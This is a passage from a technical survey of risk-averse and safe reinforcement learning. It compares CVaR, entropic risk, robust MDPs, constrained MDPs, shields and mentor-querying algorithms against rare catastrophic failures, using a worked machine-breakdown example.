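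CVaR has neither fault, and banking regulators have adopted it. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes it as the lowest mean obtainable by multiplying the probability of each outcome by at most 1/α. At the 5% level the limit is 20, so the chance of a breakdown rises from about 1% to about 20%. An operator who used 5% CVaR would still run fast for more than 20.9 per step, which may be too lenient for an owner whom one repair would bankrupt. EVaR instead limits the overall divergence between the original and altered probabilities, which allows the chance of a breakdown to rise to about 77%.

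### The parameter of entropic risk

Entropic risk weights each outcome by exp(βG), so the weight of a loss grows exponentially with its size. A breakdown lowers the return by 10,000, which gives it about 2.7 times the weight of an equally likely safe run at β = −0.0001 and about 22,000 times the weight at β = −0.001. The score of the fast run is therefore about 15 at β = −0.00001, −50 at −0.0001, −5,300 at −0.001 and −9,400 at −0.01. The objective is nearly the mean at the first of these values and nearly the worst case at the last.

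A designer who chooses β without knowing the size of the largest loss could end up anywhere in this range. β also depends on the currency unit, so a factory that starts keeping its accounts in thousands must multiply β by 1,000 to keep making the same decisions.

Entropic risk has the advantage that one can calculate it step by step. The entropic risk of a whole run is found by adding the next reward to the entropic risk of everything after it, then taking the entropic risk of that sum with the same β. Discounting complicates this because it multiplies later returns by γ at each step, which has the same effect on choices as multiplying β by γ. After 500 steps with γ = 0.99, an operator who started with β = −0.001 has an effective β of about −0.0000066 and is almost indifferent to risk. *RASR* (2022) gives an exact dynamic-programming method for the discounted case and solves EVaR problems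 by reducing them to several entropic ones.

*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) avoids the fading by dropping the discount factor. The paper proves that a stationary policy, one whose choice depends only on the current state, is then optimal for both measures, and computes it by value iteration, policy iteration or linear programming. The result requires that the process is sure to end eventually. Even then, the score can be minus infinity. For example, if each step has a 1% chance of ending the run, always running fast scores minus infinity at β = −0.001, because as the number of breakdowns in a run increases, the run's weight grows faster than its probability falls.

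### Why CVaR is hard over many steps

Dynamic programming solves an MDP backwards from the last step. It requires the best action in a state to be the same however the agent got there. This is true when the objective is the mean of the total return, but not when it is the CVaR.

Suppose that fast running earns 2.1, and that on 5% of days a flood costs the factory 50,000 before the machine starts. Before the operator knows whether there will be a flood, the worst 5% of outcomes are all flood days, so the 5% CVaR does not depend on the machine's speed on dry days. An operator who breaks ties by average earnings therefore plans to run fast. Once the day is known to be dry, the CVaR is −1,780 at fast speed and 100 at normal speed, so the operator abandons the plan even though it had allowed for a dry day, a reversal called time inconsistency.

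If floods come on only 4% of days, the worst 5% of days also includes the worst of the dry ones. The best plan is to run at normal speed on dry days and fast on flood days. A flood day belongs to the worst 5% whatever the machine does, so only its average return matters, and running fast gives a higher average. The best speed therefore depends on what has already happened, even though the machine is in the same state on both kinds of day.

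One way to restore consistency is to apply CVaR at each step, to the next reward plus the score of the remaining steps. But at every step this treats a breakdown as 20 times as likely as it is, and the caution accumulates. Over 10,000 fast steps with a reward of 1.2 each, counting every breakdown, the step-by-step score is about −188,000, equivalent to 20 breakdowns. The ordinary 5% CVaR of the same run is about −22,700, equivalent to about 3.5 breakdowns.

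### Adding the past to the state

Another solution keeps the CVaR of the total return and adds the necessary history to the state. As *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) explains, Bäuerle and Ott introduced this method in 2011. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Choose a target z for the total return.
2. Add to the state the amount b that the agent still needs to reach the target. After a reward of r, this becomes (b − r)/γ.
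3. Work backwards to find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall at the end of the run.
4. Repeat for other targets, and keep the one with the largest value of z − (expected shortfall)/α.

In the flood example, the operator can tell from the amount still needed whether the day is already in the tail. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains more generally that an agent can stay consistent with its original objective only if it knows how its present action will affect the distribution of returns as seen from the start. The agent can get this information from the running total.

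The method is correct but awkward to compute, because the running total can take any value. In 2015, Chow and colleagues instead proposed tracking the current risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. When the agent moves to a new state, its risk level is multiplied by the factor that CVaR applies to the probability of that state. Many later algorithms used this decomposition, and several papers claimed that it finds the optimal policy if the grid of risk levels is fine enough.

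*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a one-step example. The process starts in one of two states with equal probability, and the aim is to maximise the CVaR, here the average of the worst half of outcomes. One state always pays 10. In the other, the agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble that pays 100 with a probability of 60% and otherwise loses 50. Taking the 0 gives a CVaR of 0, and the gamble gives −14. The decomposition gives an optimal value of 4, which no policy can achieve, and a finer grid doesn't remove the error.

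The error arises because the decomposition reverses the order of two choices. In the definition of CVaR, the agent commits to a policy before the least favourable reweighting of probabilities is chosen, whereas the decomposition fixes the reweighting first and lets the agent choose a policy suited to it. According to Hau and colleagues, this error undermines several published algorithms and their applications, including one in motion planning for automated vehicles. They also show that a similar decomposition for EVaR gives wrong values even for a fixed policy.

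VaR does have a valid decomposition, because its two maximisations can be done in either order, but it is also the measure that does not reflect the breakdown.

The CVaR decomposition is still valid for evaluating a policy whose actions do not depend on the tracked risk level. Godbout and Durand show that when the actions do depend on it, the decomposition can overestimate the policy's CVaR. They also construct an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting risk level, so a better algorithm would not solve the problem. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

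The counterexamples do not affect Bäuerle and Ott's method, and researchers have since extended it to other utility functions and risk measures. Its main practical problem is that the agent learns the shortfall only at the end of a run, so most steps give it no feedback. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* addresses this by spreading the feedback over the run. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) also uses the running total, and applies backward induction to find an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, the step and the total.

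### Planning against a set of models

All of these objectives take the probabilities as given. A robust MDP uses a set of possible models instead and looks for the policy with the best average return in the least favourable one:

maximise over π the minimum, over P in the set 𝒫, of E[G] under π and P.

This is much less extreme than the worst case over outcomes. If the chance of a breakdown lies between zero and one in 100,000, a fast step earns at least 1.1 on average, and the robust choice is to run fast. If the chance could be as high as one in 10,000, the robust choice is to run at normal speed.

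A robust operator with 5,000 safe fast steps on record can allow for every failure rate consistent with that record, up to about one in 1,670. At that rate, a fast step has an expected reward of about −4.8, so the operator rightly chooses normal speed.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that these problems are generally hard to solve unless the set is rectangular. In a rectangular set, an imaginary opponent can choose the worst probabilities for each state, or for each state-action pair, without affecting the choices available elsewhere. With separate choices for each pair, the best values satisfy

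v(s) = max over a of [ min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) (r(s, a) + γ v(s′)) ].

One can start from any values and apply this equation repeatedly, and the error shrinks by at least a factor of γ each time.

Rectangular sets make a policy cautious because they allow combinations of worst cases that could never occur together. Suppose an engineer knows that the machine is sensitive either to heat or to cold, but not both. Each fast step breaks it with probability 0.00003 during the day if it is sensitive to heat, or at night if it is sensitive to cold. In either case, always running fast earns about 1.05 per step on average, compared with 1 at normal speed. But a rectangular set lets the opponent choose the higher failure rate for both day and night. Always running fast then appears to earn only 0.9, so the robust operator chooses normal speed.

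The same thing can happen with two actions in one state. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and the other action has these probabilities reversed. An agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. If the opponent can choose the probabilities separately for each action, it can make both lead to the bad state, so the agent has no guarantee of reaching the good one.

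Another type of set limits how many times the opponent can depart from the expected probabilities. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, the limit is k times in a run. Suppose that the machine normally never breaks, but that the opponent can force one breakdown. Over 100,000 steps, fast running earns 20,000 more than normal speed before repairs, and the breakdown costs 10,000, so fast running is better. If the opponent could force a breakdown on every fast step, fast running would be ruinous. To use this model, the agent must know how many departures have occurred, but Grand-Clément notes that the agent usually sees only the next state, not the probabilities that produced it. The designer also has to justify the choice of k.

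### Estimating the tail from few samples

A learning program has to estimate CVaR from sample runs. The usual policy-gradient method runs the policy many times, keeps the worst fraction α of the runs, and adjusts the policy to improve them. A sample of 100 runs, each with 100 fast steps, has a 37% chance of containing no breakdown. In that case the estimated 5% CVaR is 120, which makes fast running look safe.

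*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) describes another problem, called "blindness to success". The method discards every good run, so it learns slowly what made those runs good. One existing remedy mixes in a policy trained on the mean, which helps mainly when the cautious and ordinary policies choose similar actions in most states. Another divides the objective into rewards for individual steps, so that all runs contribute.

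Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with unusually large values, offers a way to use moderately bad runs as evidence about terrible ones. For many distributions, the amount y by which a loss exceeds a high threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

Pr(excess > y) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ is in the same units as the loss, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If s is the share of losses above the threshold divided by the share one wants to average over, the average loss in that smaller tail is

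CVaR ≈ u + (σ/(1 − ξ)) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ].

CVaR here measures loss, so a higher figure is worse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sampled losses exceed 100, and a designer wants the average of the worst 0.1%. Only one observation lies in that tail, but the fit uses all 50. With σ = 20, the formula gives a CVaR of about 273 if ξ = 0.2 and about 448 if ξ = 0.4. A modest error in ξ therefore has a large effect, and at ξ = 1 or above the CVaR is infinite. A lower threshold provides more data but makes the approximation less accurate.

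The method assumes that moderate losses contain information about extreme ones. The machine example has no moderate losses, because a run of 100 fast steps earns either 120 or −9,880. If a sample contains no breakdown, every run in it earns 120 and there is no tail to fit.

### A test on option hedging

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, used this estimate to train policies. Their algorithm changes one parameter at a time and recalculates the CVaR, which is impractical for a neural network with thousands of parameters. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, compute the effect of all parameters at once by automatic differentiation. At each update, their program does the following:

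1. Simulate a set of runs under the current policy and record the losses.
2. Test 20 possible thresholds between the 80th and 99th percentiles for a good fit, and select one.
3. Estimate ξ and σ from the mean and variance of the excesses, and calculate the CVaR.
4. Adjust the network to lower this CVaR, treating the threshold as fixed.

If no threshold fits, the program uses the ordinary sample CVaR.

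Pérez Mendoza and Godin's main test concerns a call option, which gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The seller loses money if the share price ends far above that level, and can reduce the loss by holding some shares. In the simulation, the share starts at 100, the fixed price is 140, and the seller can adjust the holding on each of 63 days. The share price usually moves gradually but occasionally jumps, mostly upwards. They trained one network on the extreme-value estimate and an otherwise identical one on the sample CVaR, both for the worst 0.1% of losses.

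They then tested both on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% with the largest option payoffs. Higher figures are larger losses:

| Hedging error | Sample CVaR, ordinary paths | Extreme-value, ordinary paths | Sample CVaR, extreme paths | Extreme-value, extreme paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
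| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

On the extreme paths, the extreme-value policy cut the average loss by 43%. It also did better on these paths with training sets of 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 paths, although neither method improved steadily with more data. In a separate comparison of four training runs per method, the extreme-value networks learned faster and more consistently in about the first 15 passes through the data. After about 20 passes, the two methods had similar CVaR on validation data.

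That last result limits what one can conclude, because both networks were meant to minimise the CVaR and ended up about equal on it. The extreme paths are those with the largest payoffs before hedging, which need not be the paths on which a policy loses most. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading the result as an equal reduction in overall risk. They don't report how much the results on extreme paths vary between training runs.

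The figures for the sample-CVaR policy are also hard to reconcile. About 100 of the 100,000 ordinary paths should be extreme, and about five of those should produce errors above 49.22. Yet the largest error on any ordinary path was 50.09, and a maximum that low is possible but unlikely.

The study's formula for estimating the shape ξ always gives a value below one half. It therefore understates tails heavier than that, and the rule of rejecting thresholds with ξ above 0.99 never has any effect. The test paths come from the same simulator as the training paths, so the study shows how to learn from rare events that a model already contains. It provides no evidence about jumps that the simulator leaves out, which raise the separate problem of finding failures before deployment.

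### Do the standard objectives fail for black swans?

Lee and colleagues argue that the field needs their account of misperception because the established objectives cannot handle black swans. They object that worst-case methods are too conservative, that risk-sensitive methods underestimate rare losses, and that black swans make it hard to set the thresholds in constrained MDPs, which limit a risk while maximising the mean.

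The first objection is right about the worst case over outcomes, since an investor who used that criterion would avoid any bank that could conceivably fail. The objection is weaker against robust MDPs, where the degree of caution depends on the set of models. Lee and colleagues reply that the set must grow to accommodate black swans. This can reduce reward. If the machine really breaks only once in a million fast steps, a robust operator who stays at normal speed forgoes a reward of about 0.19 per step, and will keep doing so because running at normal speed provides no evidence about running fast. But an operator of the original machine gains about 0.8 per step from the same caution.

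Lee and colleagues say that black swans have little effect on variance because they are rare. In the machine example, however, breakdowns raise the variance of a fast run from zero to about 985,000. A loss of size L with a small probability p lowers the mean by pL but raises the variance by about pL², so a large loss affects the variance far more than the mean. Their claim does hold for the variance in most small samples, but in those samples the estimated mean and CVaR miss the breakdown too. The comparison with the coin toss supports their other claim, that variance does not capture fat tails.

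Lee and colleagues extend the argument to exponential utility by approximating it as the mean plus β/2 times the variance. This works only if β times the largest loss is small, which is not the case for a catastrophe unless β is tiny. At β = −0.0001, the approximation gives about −29 for the fast run, and the exact score is about −50. At β = −0.001, it gives about −470 instead of −5,300. The approximation omits the terms that make exponential utility so sensitive to rare disasters. Lee and colleagues also point out that exponential utility is equivalent to a kind of robust objective, and infer that it may not help with black swans. But the equivalence means that exponential utility scores a policy as if bad outcomes were more likely than they are, which is what a cautious owner wants.

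Their discussion of risk-sensitive methods covers variance and exponential utility, and its criticisms do not apply to CVaR. If the model of the machine is correct, CVaR at the 5% level gives the breakdown 20 times its usual weight.

The objectives do all fail if the model gives the breakdown a probability of zero. CVaR and EVaR can only reweight outcomes that have a positive probability, and multiplying zero by 20, or by the exponential weight of 22,000, still gives zero. The worst case also covers only possible outcomes. For an operator whose control program discards breakdown readings, every objective in the table therefore gives 100 fast steps at 1.2 a score of 120. The definition of an S-black swan describes this situation, so Lee and colleagues' conclusion is correct there, though not for the reasons they give about variance.

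A robust MDP can be an exception if its set includes models in which the machine breaks. Whether it does depends on how the designer measures distance from the estimated model. Suppose the estimated probability of a breakdown is zero, and the set contains all models whose transition probabilities differ from the estimates by a total of at most 0.001. The probability of a breakdown can then be as high as 0.0005. At that probability, a fast step earns about −3.8, so the operator slows down. If the set instead limits each model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the estimated model, no model in it allows a breakdown, however large the limit, because the divergence is infinite for any model that allows an outcome the estimated model rules out. Even the first set works only if the model includes the broken state and a realistic repair cost.

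## Constraints, shields and asking for help

A constraint limits the risk of disaster directly, and the agent maximises reward within that limit. The designer has to decide how often a disaster may happen, but not how much it should count against ordinary gains. Other methods block dangerous actions one at a time, or pass the decision to someone who knows more.

### A limit on expected cost

A constrained MDP adds a cost function c and a budget B to the usual model, and asks for the policy that will

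maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ B.

Suppose that fast running earns 2.1, each breakdown has a cost of 1, and a run lasts 100 steps. Always running fast earns 110 and causes about 0.01 breakdowns per run on average. A budget of 0.001 expected breakdowns allows ten fast steps per run, which lowers the average return to 101. At the original reward of 1.2, the budget makes no difference because the best policy never runs fast.

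Most algorithms enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a surcharge on cost:

L(π, λ) = E[return] − λ (E[cost] − B).

The program improves the policy at the current surcharge, then updates the surcharge by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η (cost − B)).

The surcharge λ rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under, at a rate set by η. In the example, a fast step earns 0.1 more than a normal one on average and adds 0.0001 expected breakdowns, so the operator switches to normal speed once λ passes 1,000. With η = 10,000, a run at fast speed raises λ by 90 and a run at normal speed lowers it by 10, so the operator eventually makes about one run in ten at fast speed. The average over runs meets the budget, although no single run contains exactly ten fast steps.

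That calculation uses the true expected cost. A program that learns from recorded costs starts with λ at zero and leaves it there until the first breakdown, which comes after about 100 fast runs on average. The breakdown then raises λ to 9,990, and the operator runs at normal speed for about the next 900 runs. The budget roughly holds over many thousands of runs, but the budget does nothing to prevent the first breakdown.

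A budget for breakdowns limits their number rather than their cost, so it still constrains an operator who underestimates the repair bill. But an operator who thinks breakdowns are impossible will believe that running fast satisfies any budget.

### Why an average is not a guarantee

A policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still go far over it in some runs. If a policy costs nothing in 90% of runs and 400 in the other 10%, its average of 40 is within a budget of 50, but one run in ten exceeds that budget eightfold. A chance constraint limits how often this happens:

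Pr(Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) > B) ≤ δ.

For a single rare event the two kinds of limit nearly coincide, because the chance of at least one breakdown is never more than the expected number. Ten fast steps per run give a risk of 0.1% by either measure. An operator who completes 1,000 such runs still has a 63% chance of at least one breakdown. Under either limit, the operator can also pick one run in ten at random and use only fast steps in it, which gives that run a risk of about 1%.

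Chance constraints are harder to optimise because whether another unit of cost matters depends on how much of the budget the agent has already used. The constraint can therefore no longer be written as a sum of separate penalties. As with CVaR, one remedy is to add the running total of cost to the state.

### The network-security trial

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) compares constraints with several other methods in a simulated company network. In each 500-step episode, five agents defend the network against an intruder. They can restore an infected computer, which takes it offline, or block traffic between parts of the network. They have budgets of 50 restores, 10 restores without visible evidence of an attack, and 20 firewall changes per episode. An episode counts as catastrophic if the average alert level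 exceeds a threshold meant to indicate that the intruder has compromised many computers at once.

| Method | Independent runs | Episodes | Share of catastrophic episodes | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 3 | 140 | 0.107 | −5,149 |
| CVaR reweighting | 1 | 100 | 0.090 | −5,131 |
| Plain baseline | 1 | 200 | 0.015 | −3,937 |
| Graph baseline | 3 | 600 | 0.035 | −3,979 |
| Graph baseline with constraints | 3 | 600 | 0.000 | −6,992 |
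| Doing nothing | 3 | 140 | 0.000 | −6,792 |

Silva concludes that CVaR reweighting alone is not enough at this length of training, and that constraints reduce harm most reliably. The figures are weak evidence against CVaR. The CVaR agents had a single run of 100 episodes, half as long as the plain baseline's. Their return and catastrophe rate were close to those of random actions, so they had apparently learned very little. The method uses only the worst tenth of each batch of episodes, so 100 episodes provide few useful examples.

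The fairest comparison is between the two graph methods, which share a network architecture and have equal numbers of runs and episodes. The graph baseline had 21 catastrophes in 600 episodes, and the constrained version had none. In two further runs of 300 episodes each, the catastrophe rates were 0.063 and 0.000. If the episodes are independent, no catastrophes in 600 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.5%.

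The constraint on expected cost is less clearly responsible for the result. The budgets limit restores and firewall changes, so any effect on catastrophes is indirect. The constrained agents also have a fallback that stops them from restoring more computers once they reach the limit, and the trial does not separate the fallback's effect from the multiplier's.

Constraining the agents lowered their return by about 3,000 points, to slightly below that of a policy of doing nothing. Doing nothing also caused no catastrophes and never exceeded the downtime budget. It is odd that a defence that never acts avoids every catastrophe when agents with much higher returns do not, and this suggests that the alert threshold is a poor measure of damage.

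The trial does show that a method can stay within a budget on average and still exceed it in some episodes. Another of Silva's methods, which combines constraints with CVaR and several other features, used an average of 48.2 restores per episode, just within the budget of 50, but exceeded it in 13.8% of episodes. The constrained graph agents averaged 15.5 restores and exceeded the budget in two of 600 episodes.

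### Shields

A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any action that its model shows to be unsafe. It needs a description of the states to avoid, a model of where each action can lead, a correct reading of the current state, and a safe action to use instead.

In the machine example, the shield has to look ahead. Once the machine has broken down, the costly repair is the only action available, so the shield must act earlier, by blocking fast running. If it blocks every action that could lead to a breakdown, the operator can never run fast, however much fast running earns. If it permits every action with a risk below 0.0005, it never blocks anything, and the chance of a breakdown over 5,000 fast steps is 39%. A shield that counts fast steps and allows only ten per run would keep the risk per run at 0.1%.

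Silva's fallback is a simple shield that counts restores. This works reasonably well because a restore has a certain and immediate cost, whereas a shield that counted breakdowns would act only after the first one. The fallback can still overrun the budget slightly, because the five agents act at the same time and can each order a restore when only one remains.

Like the risk-averse objectives, a shield fails if its model gives breakdowns a probability of zero.

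### Learned danger signals and human blocking

When nobody can write down a model of the danger, a program can try to learn one. As a deep reinforcement learning agent learns to avoid dangerous states, they disappear from its recent experience, and it may then forget that they are dangerous. To address this, Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, trained a second network to predict whether a catastrophe was imminent, and penalised the agent in proportion to this "intrinsic fear". Their agents solved small test problems on which ordinary agents repeatedly failed, and scored higher on several Atari games.

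The fear network learns from examples, so the agent has to experience catastrophes before the network can predict them. The network also needs warning signs it can detect. The machine shows none before a breakdown, so a network whose only input is the machine's state can learn only how often breakdowns occur.

Saunders and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to avoid the first catastrophe as well. A person watched an agent learn to play Atari games and blocked its catastrophic actions. A classifier trained on those decisions later took over. In two of the three games, where catastrophes were easy to recognise, the method prevented all of them. In the third it only reduced them, because the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged. Saunders and colleagues also estimated that more complex environments would require an impractical amount of human labour.

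Silva tests a recent related method. A network trained on 180 recorded episodes predicts whether the agents will exceed a budget within the next 100 steps, and a shield uses the prediction to reject risky actions. The predictions of downtime overruns were almost perfect on held-out data. With the shield, the combined method exceeded the restore budget in 5.0% of episodes, compared with 13.8% without it. The 5.0% figure comes from 100 episodes of a single run.

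Overruns of the restore budget are unusually easy to predict. Unlike breakdowns, they are common in the data, build up gradually, and can be tracked through running totals that the network receives as inputs.

The shield also did badly on firewall changes, with 31% of episodes over budget and an average of 105 changes against a limit of 20. Its rule may be partly responsible. The shield first checks whether an action would leave any budget exceeded. Once the agents have made too many firewall changes, every action fails this check, even doing nothing, and the shield then ranks actions mainly by their predicted effect on downtime.

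### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Suppose a breakdown destroys the machine for good. An agent that learns by trying every action will eventually destroy the machine, and will then have no use for what it learned. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that the problem is hopeless for an agent with no other source of information, because any untried action could turn out very well or disastrously. Their agent can ask a mentor to show what the mentor would do in the current situation.

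In round t the agent sees a situation xₜ and chooses an action yₜ. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, provided that none has happened before. The probability of surviving all T rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs, and the agent's regret is

R = Π μₜ(xₜ, mentor's action) − Π μₜ(xₜ, yₜ).

A fast step has a payoff of 0.9999. The payoffs of 5,000 fast steps add up to 4,999.5 out of a possible 5,000, but their product is only 0.61.

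Online learning usually aims for average regret per round to approach zero, which is far too weak a goal when mistakes can be catastrophic. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds errs in only 0.1% of them, but if each mistake carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, its chance of survival is about 0.004%. Plaut and colleagues require total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows. They also require the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero, so that it gradually becomes self-sufficient.

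The agent never sees the payoffs. This is realistic, because people can see whether a catastrophe has happened but not how likely it was.

### Similar situations

An agent that asks rarely has to apply old advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that for any two situations x and x′,

|μₜ(x, mentor's action at x) − μₜ(x, mentor's action at x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

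Suppose the mentor chooses to run the machine fast when it is at 20 degrees, and L is 0.00001 per degree. An agent that follows this advice at 22 degrees lowers its chance of surviving the round by at most 0.00002. The assumption would fail if the bearings seized at exactly 60 degrees, because advice given at 59.9 degrees could then be fatal at 60.1. A better description of the situation would treat those two temperatures as far apart.

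Plaut and colleagues prove that similarity alone is not enough. If the agent asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even with a perfectly safe mentor. In their proof, they divide the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from advice about another.

For example, with a million rounds, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and situations spread evenly between 0 and 1, a wrong action lowers the chance of surviving that round by 0.000025 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 times learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000. It guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds, so its chance of surviving all million rounds is about 0.001%.

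The agent therefore also needs to know that the mentor follows a fairly simple rule. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the possible rules cover every combination of answers. Rules of the form "run fast below a certain temperature" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule chooses normal speed at the lower of two temperatures and fast speed at the higher one. When the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also come from distributions that are not too concentrated. For fully adversarial situations, they require a stricter measure of simplicity, the Littlestone dimension, to be finite.

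### When to ask

The algorithm keeps a list of candidate rules that the mentor might be following, with a weight for each. In every round it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer.
2. Choose a candidate at random according to the weights, and see which action it recommends. (After a random query, use one that agrees with the mentor.)
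3. Look for the most similar stored situation in which the mentor took that action.
4. If it is too far away, or there is none, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action and store the case. Otherwise, take the recommended action.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how harmful each mistake can be. Total regret is at most roughly the number of mistakes times L times the distance threshold.

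The algorithm becomes simple when the machine is always in the same running state. If the mentor always chooses normal speed, the agent stores one example of it. Whenever a candidate rule recommends fast speed, the agent finds no stored example and asks the mentor again, so it never runs the machine fast unless it has seen the mentor do so.

Let n be the number of features that describe a situation, d the VC dimension, σ a measure of how spread out the situations are, and D the largest distance between two of them. For two possible actions, and up to constant factors, Plaut and colleagues prove that

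regret ≤ (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T,

number of queries ≤ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ).

If we ignore the logarithm, T must grow eightfold to halve the bound on regret with one feature, and about two-million-fold with ten features.

### From survival to reward

A useful agent must do more than avoid catastrophe, since an agent can do that by never acting. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to MDPs in which the agent can't return from some states and is never reset. There may be infinitely many states, so the agent can't ask about each one.

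Regret here means the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state. Some earlier work compares the two only in the states the agent reaches. By that standard, an agent that destroys its machine on the first step performs perfectly from then on, because nobody could do better with a destroyed machine. Under the new definition, the agent's regret includes all the reward the mentor would have earned.

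The proof has three stages. The first takes an algorithm that learns the correct action after every step and converts it into one that learns only from occasional random queries. The second adds the distance check, which makes the algorithm avoid catastrophes. The third shows that the same algorithm also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The last stage works because "catastrophe" can mean any departure from the mentor's path. Suppose the agent's total chance of leaving that path is 1%. At every step, the agent is then at least 99% likely to be where the mentor would have been, so being in the wrong state reduces its expected reward per step by at most 1% of the maximum. A small total chance of departure therefore keeps the average loss small, even over a long run.

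Up to constants and logarithms, the average regret and the share of steps with a query are both at most T^(−1/(2n+2)). This falls very slowly if a situation has many features:

| Features (n) | Bound for a run of 1,000,000 steps | Length of run for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |

A camera image has thousands of features, so for most real systems the guarantee shows only what is possible in principle. Plaut and colleagues agree that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to build a list of candidate rules, which takes a lot of computation, and judge perfectly how unfamiliar each situation is, which no existing detector can do. They suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of queries.

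The agent also learns nothing from its rewards, so it isn't guaranteed to outperform the mentor. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Kosoy that can do better. If the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, Kosoy's agent eventually earns as much as the best policy. But the method assumes finitely many states and a finite list of hypotheses about the world.

### Pessimism with a mentor

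*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that uses worst-case estimates to decide when to ask for help. The agent assigns a probability to each possible model of the world and updates it by Bayes' rule. It selects models in order of probability until their total probability reaches a fixed threshold β, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across those models. This resembles a robust MDP, except that the set of models depends on the evidence.

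To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities. The mentor chooses the action if it would get more reward in that world than the agent's pessimistic estimate plus some random noise, or if the pessimistic estimate is zero.

Suppose the agent assigns 99% probability to a model in which the machine never breaks and 1% to one in which it breaks once in 10,000 fast steps. With β = 0.95, the set contains only the first model, and the agent runs fast. With β = 0.995, the set contains both, and the agent chooses normal speed. To choose β, the designer therefore needs some idea of how improbable the true danger will seem to the agent.

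Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues count this among the guarantees that disregard earlier errors, because it compares the agent and the mentor from wherever the agent has ended up. The method is also idealised. It requires the true world to be among the agent's models, and exact updating by Bayes' rule is usually impractical in a complex environment.

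### When the mentor misperceives the danger too

Suppose the mentor thinks the machine can't break and always runs it fast. An agent using Plaut and colleagues' algorithm stores this as an example and does the same. Over 5,000 steps, the mentor and the agent each have a 39% chance of destroying the machine. The agent's regret is zero, because regret measures only how much worse the agent does than the mentor.

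Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the quality of the mentor. They think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to give up the application. This is sensible advice, but the people involved believe an S-black swan is impossible, so everyone, including the mentor, will think the mentor is safe.

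A reckless mentor can also lead a pessimistic agent to take risks. With β = 0.995, the agent in the example would run the machine at normal speed without a mentor. But it draws the model without breakdowns 99% of the time, and in that model the mentor's fast running earns 1.2 per step instead of 1. Unless the random noise is larger than this difference, the agent hands control to the mentor, who runs the machine fast. About half of all such machines would survive 7,000 fast steps. After about that many steps without a breakdown, the model with breakdowns becomes too improbable to stay in the set, and the agent starts to run the machine fast by itself.

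Errors on the side of caution are safer. An agent that imitates a mentor whose judgments follow Tversky and Kahneman's curves is too cautious, but it never breaks the machine. When a human blocks actions that seem dangerous, such an error can persist indefinitely, because no one finds out whether the danger was real.

The agent can also fail to ask a mentor who knows better. It asks only when a situation looks unfamiliar based on its own description of that situation. If the description omits bearing wear, a machine about to fail looks identical to a new one, and the agent relies on advice the mentor gave about the new one.

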